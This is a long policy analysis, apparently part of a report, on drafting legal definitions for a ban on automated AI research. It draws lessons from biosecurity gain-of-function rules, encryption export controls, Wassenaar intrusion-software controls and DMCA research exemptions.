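> *Capacity clause (illustration).* No person may recklessly develop an AI system that has the capacity to develop new AI instead of humans.

Read literally, this wording covers a great deal. A good coding agent can already train a small program to sort photographs, from start to finish, without human help. That program is new AI, and the agent made it instead of a human. Prosecutors wouldn't charge the maker of every coding agent, so they would have to choose whom to charge, and the law contains no criteria for choosing. A court might avoid this problem by reading "new AI" as frontier models only. It would then have to decide how much of the work an agent must be able to do before it acts "instead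 of" people, and in a criminal case serious doubt about the meaning should favor the defendant. If a department published its own answer, the court might not adopt it.

A narrower version might look like this:

> *Approval clause (illustration).* No person may knowingly allow an AI system at a covered developer to start a pretraining experiment unless an employee with authority to refuse the experiment has approved it in advance. The Department shall define "pretraining experiment" by regulation and designate covered developers according to the computing power they control.

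This clause would probably survive a vagueness challenge because it concerns a dated, logged event, and a manager can know whether her agents are starting experiments without approval. The department's power is express and limited. Of the test activities, the clause forbids the unapproved pretraining experiments and permits the approved ones. It doesn't apply to the data loader repair or the test for a dangerous capability.

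It also permits most of the automated AI research now under way. Agents could keep rewriting kernels and running reinforcement learning without approval. If companies moved their unapproved experiments from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the department could try to widen its definition, but developers would cite *Cargill* and would have a good case. Congress could prevent that shift by replacing "pretraining" with "training", but this would require a signature for every small model that an agent trains while researching how to make the next one more honest.

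## How biology has defined research of concern

Governments began to regulate dangerous biology in the 1970s, and since 2012 the United States has changed its definition of risky research about every two or three years. Biologists have the same dual-use problem as AI developers. An experiment that shows how a virus could evade a vaccine helps people design the next vaccine, but would also help anyone who wanted to defeat one. Scientists, funding agencies and, in one case, a court have had to apply the biological definitions, which gives them a track record that the AI bills and treaty drafts lack.

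### A treaty that doesn't mention research

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention uses a purpose test. Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

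The article names no microbes, so it covers organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972. It also refers to quantities, which makes it possible to check a stated purpose against a physical amount. A vaccine laboratory might plausibly hold a few grams of anthrax bacteria, but not a ton. An inspector of AI research could similarly compare the chip time a project used with the amount its stated purpose would need.

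Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't mention research. The nearest verb is "develop", which also led to disputes under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty over where research ends and development begins. A government can do a lot of work on small quantities of a dangerous germ before anyone could show that it was developing a weapon.

In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that tested this boundary. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had made a harmless relative of anthrax in it. Defense intelligence officials planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had modified, so they could check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

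The government called all three projects defensive. Critics focused on the bomblet because the treaty's exception for protective purposes appears in the paragraph on germs and toxins but not in the one on weapons. Officials replied that the copy lacked a fuse and other parts. Nobody ruled on the question. The treaty has no inspectorate, the United States had rejected a draft protocol for inspections that July, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

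### From seven experiments to fifteen agents

In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to make a contraceptive for mice reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus, and that the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. They had no hostile purpose, so a purpose test would have been no help. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed that reviewers look at effects instead. It listed seven "experiments of concern", which would

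- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one virulent
- make a microbe spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn it into a weapon

The committee wanted university biosafety committees to review these experiments before anyone did them. Its list has lasted well. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the categories in the American policy of 2026 were already in the Fink report.

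The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a government advisory body, proposed a more general definition in 2007. It defined dual-use research of concern as research that scientists could "reasonably anticipate" would yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. "Reasonably anticipate" lets a committee judge a project at the proposal stage. "Directly" keeps the definition from covering most of biology, since almost any discovery about how cells work might eventually help someone make a weapon. Both terms leave a great deal to the reviewer's judgment, and competent virologists can disagree about how direct a misuse would be.

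The US government's 2012 policy combined a list of agents with a list of effects. A reviewer first checked whether the project used any of fifteen agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. If it did, the reviewer checked whether it produced, aimed to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce any of seven effects, most of them similar to Fink's. The reviewer applied the advisory board's broader definition only if the project met both conditions.

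The order of the steps saved a lot of work. A scientist who studied yeast could stop at the first step, so only a small group of researchers had to predict effects, and fewer still had to think about misuse. A project could meet the second step through its aim, its result or its foreseeable effect, which closed some of the gaps left by a test of purpose or output alone. A second policy in 2014 gave much of the reviewing to research institutions, which had a year to set up the necessary committees, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2014), the US government's main funder of biomedical research.

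The weakness was the list itself. It omitted the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It included smallpox but not horsepox, an apparently extinct relative, and a Canadian team announced in 2017 that it had rebuilt horsepox from DNA ordered by mail. Recreating an extinct agent was one of the seven effects, but only for agents on the list. (The American policy wouldn't have applied anyway, since the work took place in Canada with private money.)

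### The Dutch government and the flu manuscript

The 2012 policy came out during an international argument over bird flu research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Flu affects ferrets much as it affects people. A second group, in Wisconsin, got a similar result with a hybrid virus. The two studies led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

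Fouchier wanted to publish in *Science*, an American journal. The Dutch government told him that sending the manuscript abroad was an export of sensitive technology and required a licence under EU rules on dual-use goods. He applied under protest, got the licence in April 2012 and published in June. His employer then sought a court ruling that he had never needed the licence.

The EU rules exempted information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they defined as work done principally to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a specific practical aim. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption covered Fouchier's H5N1 study. It found that the study had a practical aim, which was to find out how H5N1 could become transmissible through the air. It also found that Fouchier's group had combined techniques in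 a new way, even though other scientists had already published the individual techniques.

An appeals court set this judgment aside in 2015. It held that the medical center had no remaining interest in the case because the government had granted the licence. The court did not decide what counts as basic research, so scientists still lack an authoritative answer from the Dutch courts.

Fouchier had defended a risky experiment by arguing that it would help with flu surveillance and vaccines, which made the research look less basic and weakened his case for the exemption. An exemption for "basic AI research" would probably cause the same dispute. Agents that run pretraining experiments study how neural networks learn, which sounds like basic research, but their employer plans to use the results in its next model.

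The licence also came too late to control much. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta months before the government intervened, and editors and reviewers had already read the paper.

### A pause, then a very quiet review board

In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a microbe new or stronger abilities. It also asked scientists with current projects to stop voluntarily, as MPR News reported in *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). The pause covered only projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals "via the respiratory route". *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes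 that agency heads could waive the pause only for research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

Even this narrow definition covered work that few people wanted to stop. The MERS virus doesn't normally make mice ill, so researchers adapt it to mice before testing drugs on them, which makes it more harmful in a mammal. The pause halted 21 projects at first, and NIH later exempted 10 of them, including MERS studies of this kind, though some counts differ slightly.

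The Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review process in December 2017. The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which are microbes that somebody has made more transmissible or virulent and that are likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. It excluded vaccine development and production, as well as surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses from nature. Manufacturers need the vaccine exception because they routinely alter flu viruses to make them grow faster.

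In the first five years or so, the department's review group considered only three projects. That could mean very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that researchers and NIH staff weren't referring the projects that did. The government's biosecurity advisers took the second possibility seriously, and in 2023 they recommended a broader definition and an end to the blanket exceptions for surveillance and vaccines.

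One disputed grant shows how much the framework depended on expectations. NIH had decided that experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, run through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. As a precaution, it required a report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that one altered virus had unexpectedly made mice sicker, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed the accusation. A numerical limit is a sensible addition to a foreseeable-effect test, provided that somebody reports the results, and an AI rule could use one for surprising jumps in a model's scores.

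Researchers could also conclude that they didn't need to ask. In 2022 scientists at Boston University gave an early strain of the COVID-19 virus the spike protein of a later one and tested the result on mice. NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), the altered virus was less lethal than the original, so the university may well have been right about the danger. But the government learned of the experiment from the news, and would have learned of it the same way if the university had been wrong.

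### What happened when the list disappeared

The Biden administration tried to fix these problems in a policy published in May 2024, which had two categories. Category 1 still combined a list of agents with a list of effects, but the list of agents was much longer and included most of the microbes in the second-highest risk group, according to NIH. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the White House gave an example of work that would need scrutiny, in which scientists repeatedly infect human cells in dishes so that a pathogen evolves better ways to enter them.

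The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), requiring officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as research that both seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant societal consequences".

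*Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* observes that the outcomes came from the older policies, but the second part was new to the people who now had to apply it. The order also had no list of agents. Its seven outcomes applied to any infectious agent or toxin, so only the phrase "significant societal consequences" separated dangerous research from much of ordinary microbiology.

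NIH's *Implementation Update* of June 18, 2025 gave researchers until June 30 to find dangerous projects among their own grants and allowed no exceptions for projects that met the definition. According to *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, researchers and NIH's own policy office reportedly had trouble applying the criteria consistently.

By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended. Twelve of these fell under the outcome "conferring" resistance to treatment. The group says that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes behind resistance that already exists in patients, or the genes that help the bacterium survive treatment and evade the immune system. Some were meant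 to weaken the bacterium.

The wording was only partly to blame. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. NIH's account, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, doesn't really contradict this. According to NIH, staff identified every project that "could potentially" fall under the definition, then "inappropriately" removed those they thought did not, and Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. So the reviewers could apply the definition, at least to their own satisfaction, but their superiors enforced a wider one.

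The 2012 list of fifteen agents did not include the tuberculosis bacterium, and even projects using listed agents normally received a risk management plan. Under the 2025 order, projects with the same kinds of effects were suspended whatever agent they used. Forty organizations joined a letter from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) warning that the suspensions would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests. Gillum (2025), in *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, criticized the order's vague definitions and described a "policy vacuum" for the people who run laboratory safety. The vacuum lasted much longer than planned because officials missed the order's deadlines (Reason, 2025).

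### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), moves from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" do so is a separate category, which agencies may fund after an independent board reviews it.

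| Rule | Agents covered | Required link to the effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 listed agents and toxins | Aimed at, produced or reasonably anticipated | Risk management plan |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS, MERS | Reasonably anticipated | No new funding |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | Reasonably anticipated | Review before funding |
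| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Sought or achieved | Suspension |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Sought, achieved or at "substantial risk" | No federal funding; review if only "potential" |

Whether a project needs a review or has to be given up now depends on whether its risk is potential or substantial. Under the policy, an outcome has "potential" if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number for either level, so a virologist who sees a one-in-ten chance that her experiment will widen a virus's host range can't tell which applies. The board can answer her. Wain-Hobson praises the policy for having a separate category for uncertain cases, arguing that no list can cover everything biologists will think of.

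Other experts are less happy with the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter control of this research, but in a report excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* he says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026) thinks the categories are broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks. Companies that sell DNA by mail face a similar change. In October, their screening standard changed from whether an order resembles a listed sequence to what the sequence does. Shortly before the change, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

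Researchers still classify their own work, but with more supervision than before. They must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition, their institution must certify the application, and the funding agency checks the statement. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the prohibited definition must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report this can cost up to five years of federal funding.

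The policy was not yet fully in effect in late 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the implementation date, but agencies have until January 2027 to issue some of their guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects still on hold from 2025 stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements.

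The policy also binds only institutions that take federal funds. Others are just "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) highlights the policy's statement that Congress would have to act to cover everyone. The policy does not bind other countries, and Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, worry that domestic limits may give rivals an opportunity.

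### Borrowing the method for AI

Two features of the biological rules seem worth copying. The first is the combination of a short list of agents with a list of effects, which let most scientists see quickly that the rules did not cover their work. The second is review before funding, when reviewers can still change an experiment and nobody yet knows the dangerous result. For AI, that review would have to be tied to a licence instead of a grant, since frontier companies fund their own research.

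The list is much harder to copy. A drafter might try this:

> *List-and-effects clause (illustration).* A developer must obtain a licence before AI systems carry out all or most of any project that (a) modifies a model on the regulator's list and (b) is intended, or can reasonably be expected, to make AI training cheaper or AI systems better at research.

This clause does not cover either set of pretraining experiments among the test activities, with or without human approval, because the agents train small new models from scratch and never use a listed one. It does not cover the faster kernel either. It covers the search for a less deceptive model if the agents start from a listed model and the method is likely to improve that model's research ability as well. Biologists who want a more dangerous flu virus generally have to start with a flu virus, but experiments on almost any model can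 lead to a better way to train a frontier model.

The regulator would also have to keep rewriting a list of AI models. Anthrax is as dangerous as it was in 2012, but a frontier model from 2024 is now unremarkable. MIRI's treaty drafts avoid this problem by listing kinds of research instead. Like the 2025 order, they define research by its effects and have no equivalent of biology's list of agents.

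Listing developers instead of models, as the approval clause in the previous section does, would cover the pretraining experiments and the kernel again. It would exempt everyone outside the listed companies. Inside them, every project would meet the criterion in the first step, and most would also meet the one in the second, because the companies' business is selling cheaper and more capable models. The 2014 pause halted 21 projects in a field where most scientists do other kinds of research. At a frontier AI company, a similar definition could require a licence for most of the technical work.

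American policy also does not restrict purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Otherwise, someone can design a dangerous virus on a computer without restriction until a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a group that will monitor the use of AI in biology in the meantime. AI research is entirely computational, so it has no later laboratory step to restrict, and the nearest thing to a physical checkpoint is access to enough chips.

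Late enforcement is even less useful for AI than it was in the Dutch case, because models can be copied. A reader of the H5N1 paper still needed a virus, animals, a secure laboratory and considerable skill. Someone with suitable chips who steals a model's parameters can immediately run as many copies as the chips will hold. A stolen training method is less immediately useful, because the thief must first pay for a training run.

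Self-classification would also be harder. A biologist may propose a few projects a year and can think about each one, but agents can start hundreds of experiments in a day. The person responsible could classify the whole program in advance and set limits on what the agents may try, with experiments stopping automatically if a result exceeds those limits. This would be faster than the 24-hour report in the biology policy, but the company's own staff would still write the program description that sets the limits.

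## How cryptography and security research were defined in law

American biology policy works mainly through research funding, while export law controls who may send a product or technical knowledge to whom. The United States has long applied export law to encryption, and since 2013 governments have tried to apply it to hacking tools. Because people who defend computer networks use much the same software as people who attack them, drafters had to find wording that spared the defenders. A ban on automated AI research would similarly have to spare safety researchers.

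### The 56-bit line

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a license from the State Department. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. President Clinton then moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses.

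The export rules depended partly on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key is about 65,000 (2^16) times as hard to guess as a 40-bit one. In the early 1990s American companies could export 40-bit products fairly easily, and Netscape offered a weaker browser abroad than at home. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the export version in about eight days.

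In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of goods to control, lifted its controls on ordinary encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. Five months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The intelligence agencies presumably liked the 56-bit limit because they could break keys that short.

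A key-length limit is easy to apply because an exporter can look up the number in the product's specification. But the limit became outdated as keys got longer. The encryption standard that the United States adopted in 2001 uses keys of at least 128 bits, so almost every phone and web browser soon exceeded it. Governments kept the 56-bit limit on the list and used exceptions to exempt products they did not want to control. One exception, for mass-market software, originally had a 64-bit limit. Wassenaar members dropped that limit in 2000, but it still appears in the American regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed to amend.

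Like limits on key length, thresholds for training computation, such as the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, will cover more and more ordinary products as chips get cheaper. They also become too lax, because developers can train stronger models under the same fixed limit over time. Key-length limits don't have this second problem, since a 40-bit cipher never gets stronger.

In 2009 the Wassenaar states added an exclusion based on a product's "primary function". It exempts a product from the controls if its main function is something other than information security, computing, communication or networking, and the encryption only supports that function. The exclusion covers a car that encrypts its software updates, but not a messaging program. This test is easier to apply than a purpose test for research, because an official can see what a product mostly does without asking why anyone made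 it.

The exclusion would work poorly for AI. A ban on AI systems whose primary function is AI research would miss general coding agents, which do much of that research. If the ban instead covered projects whose primary function is AI research, a frontier company could say that a kernel it had made faster also serves its customers.

### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, the human-readable text that a computer translates into binary object code. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license to export any description of it, including instructions in plain English. After he sued in 1995, the department dropped the license requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions.

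Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to criticize the rule's definition. The regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short string that nobody can reverse. Hash functions have many uses besides secrecy. Snuffle, which took up less than four printed pages, showed how to build an encryption system around one. Bernstein left out the hash function, so the code he wanted to publish couldn't encrypt anything. Drafters of an AI ban should expect similar demonstrations that a few pages of code can turn a permitted component into a forbidden one.

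The Commerce Department's later rules exempted source code printed on paper but not the same code on a disk. In 1997 volunteers in Europe used this exemption to rebuild PGP, a popular encryption program, by scanning printed books that contained its source code. The department had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (May 1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get official permission before speaking. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that cryptographers use code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code is still protected even though it also controls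 a computer. The dissenting judge thought that most people who receive encryption code want to use it and have no interest in any ideas it expresses, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

The majority also objected to the procedure. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had ninety days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code.

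According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government then relaxed its rules on publicly available source code, and the court returned the case to the trial judge without ruling. She dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein couldn't show that the new rules threatened him, and so lacked standing. Bernstein wrote in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) that a government lawyer had assured the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the regulations. That assurance offers less protection than a judgment, since a later government might take a different view.

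The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the appellate ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were on the control list. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he would need a license to export it electronically if the code was on the list. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that what the code can do matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that the government must show real harms that the rule would reduce. The court did not decide whether national security outweighed Junger's interest, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under the relaxed rules.

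These cases bear most directly on any rule against publishing AI methods, such as the one in MIRI's treaty drafts. A paper that explains a new training method is at least as close to ordinary speech as Bernstein's code was. The Ninth Circuit panel said that to block publication on security grounds, the government would have to prove that publication would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Publishing a method that makes training 5 percent cheaper would fall far short of that standard. A licensing system for papers would be more likely to survive in court if it had clear criteria, short deadlines and a prompt appeal to a judge, but a court could still strike it down.

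A model's trained parameters are more like object code, since nobody reads them to learn an idea, and neither court decided how much protection object code gets. Neither opinion helps much with code that an AI agent wrote. A ban on running certain experiments would avoid most of these problems because it would regulate what a company does with its chips and leave its researchers free to describe their ideas. But they could also publish a method that somebody in another country could use immediately.

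### "Intrusion software"

In 2013 the Wassenaar states addressed spyware, which companies were selling to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Their definition of intrusion software had two requirements. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. Second, it must extract or change data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excluded a few kinds of legitimate software by name, including debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices.

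The states controlled equipment and software for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it. They also controlled the technology, roughly the technical know-how, for developing it. They didn't control intrusion software itself, which would have made people who traveled with infected laptops exporters.

The definition describes a technique that defenders also use. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find the weak points before criminals do. A tester's software has to get past the antivirus program and make the target run outside instructions, because a real attacker's software would do the same.

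When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed an American version in May 2015, it confirmed that the rule would cover penetration-testing products. The rule would also cover "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Almost all exports to countries other than Canada would need a license. The agency would normally refuse a license for anything that included or supported a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The license requirement would also apply to "deemed exports", which occur when someone shares controlled knowledge with a foreign citizen inside the United States, so a researcher in California might have needed a license to explain a flaw to a foreign colleague.

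The agency had asked the public whether the rule would hurt legitimate security research, and it received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports three main objections from the commenters: the definitions described their targets inaccurately and covered more than the drafters intended, the license requirements burdened legitimate business, and the control on technology for developing intrusion software could "cripple" legitimate research. *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, warned that the burden on companies could be prohibitive.

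The control on technology was probably the most damaging part. Someone who reports a flaw usually has to explain how to exploit it, or the software's maker may not believe it is serious. That explanation could also help somebody develop intrusion software. Read literally, the rule could require an American to get a license before warning a German company about a flaw in its product, and the flaw would remain unfixed while the application was pending.

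The agency couldn't fix this alone because the wording came from an international list. The United States abandoned its draft and went back to the other Wassenaar states, which agreed to three main changes in December 2017.

| 2013 control | What it covered by mistake | 2017 repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | Defensive tools that run captured spyware or exchange data with it | "Generation, command and control, or delivery" |
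| Technology for developing intrusion software | Explanations of a flaw or an attack | Does not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" |
| Software for delivering intrusion software | Possibly some ordinary update systems | Does not apply to software limited to updates that the system's owner or administrator authorizes |

The first change replaced two broad terms, operating and communicating with the software, with a narrower one, "command and control." Under the old wording, an antivirus laboratory that runs captured spyware on an isolated computer is arguably "operating" it, and a program that records the spyware's network traffic may be communicating with it. In the industry, "command and control" means directing software on machines that an attacker has broken into. Penetration testers also do this, so the new wording still covers some of their products.

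The second repair defines each exempt activity by who receives the information and what they need it for. Vulnerability disclosure means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". Incident response means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it. A researcher who sells a flaw to a spyware company is not covered by either definition, even if she sells the same file she would have sent to the software's maker. A second note preserves governments' right to check that people who claim the exemption qualify for it.

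The update exception applies only if the updated software is neither intrusion software nor one of the controlled tools. Without that condition, a spyware company could have avoided the controls by calling its delivery system an updater.

These changes did not alter the definition of intrusion software, which still covers both defenders' and attackers' software. The drafters used exemptions to separate the two, apparently having given up on doing so by technique.

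The United States put the revised controls into a rule in October 2021, along with a new license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. When an American company wants to send a penetration-testing product abroad, the regulations don't apply if the software is already published. If the software is on the control list, the exception generally lets the company export it without applying for a license, except to a few heavily sanctioned countries. The exception doesn't cover government customers in a longer list of countries, apart from some police and emergency-response work in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. In a shorter list of countries, it doesn't cover most private customers either, but it still covers banks, insurers, hospitals, subsidiaries of American companies, and anyone who receives the product for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

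Finally, the company can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. That permission distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in, and the 2013 definition hadn't mentioned it. An exporter can't protect itself by not asking how the product will be used, because having "reason to know" is enough to rule out the exception.

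Opinions differ on how well the exception works. The agency estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new intrusion-software categories would qualify for it and that only 50 would need a license application. But it had no export data for those categories, so it extrapolated from much broader statistics. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful only for "a narrow subset" of exports. Both could be right, since an exporter that doesn't need a license may still have to pay a lawyer to confirm it.

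Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) gives March 7, 2022, as the effective date of the corrected rule, more than eight years after the Wassenaar states agreed on the first definition.

### The same repair in an AI ban

A drafter could adapt the disclosure exemption like this:

> *Correction clause (illustration).* The prohibition does not apply to finding or reporting a dangerous behavior of an AI system, or to analyzing it with the people responsible for correcting it, for the purpose of correcting it.

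Of the test activities, this clause would protect testing for a dangerous capability, provided the results go to people who can act on them. It would probably not protect the search for a less deceptive model. The security exemption could stop at reporting and analysis because nobody had restricted the next step, writing a patch. In AI the next step is often more training, which the ban restricts. If the clause also exempted correcting a model, a company could describe much capabilities research as correction, since giving wrong answers is also a fault.

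The recipient test is also weaker for AI research. In computer security, the person who finds a flaw and the company that fixes it are often unconnected, so a message between them leaves a record that an official can check. At a frontier AI company, the people who correct a model may work alongside those who make it more capable, or be the same people. An inspector would learn more from a recipient test if the recipient were a regulator or an outside evaluator.

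The owner's permission has no good equivalent in AI research. A company that has its agents improve its own model on its own chips has every owner's permission, but the people the ban is meant to protect own neither the model nor the chips.

### Good faith, judged afterwards

American copyright law tried a different way to protect researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to get around the technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Congress realized that this could outlaw the study of weak encryption, so section 1201(g) of the copyright code exempts "good faith encryption research". The U.S. Copyright Office lists four conditions:

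- the researcher obtained the encrypted copy lawfully
- breaking the lock is necessary for the research
- the researcher made a good-faith effort to get the copyright owner's permission first
- the work doesn't infringe copyright or break any other law

Courts must also consider how the researcher shared the results, and whether this was more likely to advance knowledge or to help people copy works illegally. Other factors are the researcher's training or employment, and whether and when she gave her findings to the copyright owner. Lecture slides published by USENIX, an association for computing research, summarize the qualifications test as "Ph.D., job?" According to the slides, a separate exception for computer security testing requires actual permission, while encryption researchers only have to ask for it.

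This offered little comfort to Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. In September 2000, a music-industry group invited the public to try to remove its digital watermarks, hidden signals meant to control copying. Felten's team succeeded and turned down the prize money, which would have required them to keep their methods secret. They planned to present a paper in April 2001, but withdrew it after a lawyer for the recording industry wrote that publication could expose them to legal action under the copyright act. The industry later said it had never intended to sue.

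Felten's group asked a federal court to declare that they could publish their paper. They presented it that August without being sued, and in November the judge dismissed the case because he saw no live dispute. No court ever decided whether section 1201(g), the exemption for encryption research, protected them, and it might not have, since a watermark isn't encryption.

Section 1201(g) failed to reassure Felten's team partly because some of its factors concern what happens after the research, such as whether the researcher publishes her findings or sends them to the owner. When she breaks a digital lock, nobody can tell her for certain that she is acting lawfully, because that depends partly on what she does next and how a judge later sees it. A large company can accept that risk, but a university team that gets a threatening letter two weeks before a conference will often withdraw, even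 if it would probably win in court.

Researchers later found a more reliable route in the exemptions from the ban that the Librarian of Congress can grant for three years at a time. In a filing for the 2015 round, the cryptographer Matthew Green supported an exemption for good-faith security research on software. Open Casebook's *Week 11* notes that the Librarian granted it that year, later dropped a condition requiring compliance with other laws, and has renewed it since. This exemption also requires good faith, but researchers can point out troublesome conditions at each renewal, and the Librarian can change them without waiting for Congress.

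A good-faith exception to an AI ban would leave safety researchers in much the same position as Felten's team. Suppose a company trying to make a model less deceptive found a method that also improved the model's coding. Its good faith would depend partly on whether it used the method in its next product, which it might decide a year later. Even an honest company therefore couldn't be sure at the start that its project was legal. A dishonest company could keep its plans vague until the research was finished.

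### Timing and territory

The intrusion-software exemptions depend mostly on facts that people can check beforehand, such as who will receive a file and whether a network's owner has agreed to a test. Export law also lets people ask the government in advance how an item is classified. Junger sent the Commerce Department his computer programs on June 12, 1997, and received an answer on July 4. A three-week wait would be tolerable if an AI regulator classified whole research programs, but not if it classified each experiment.

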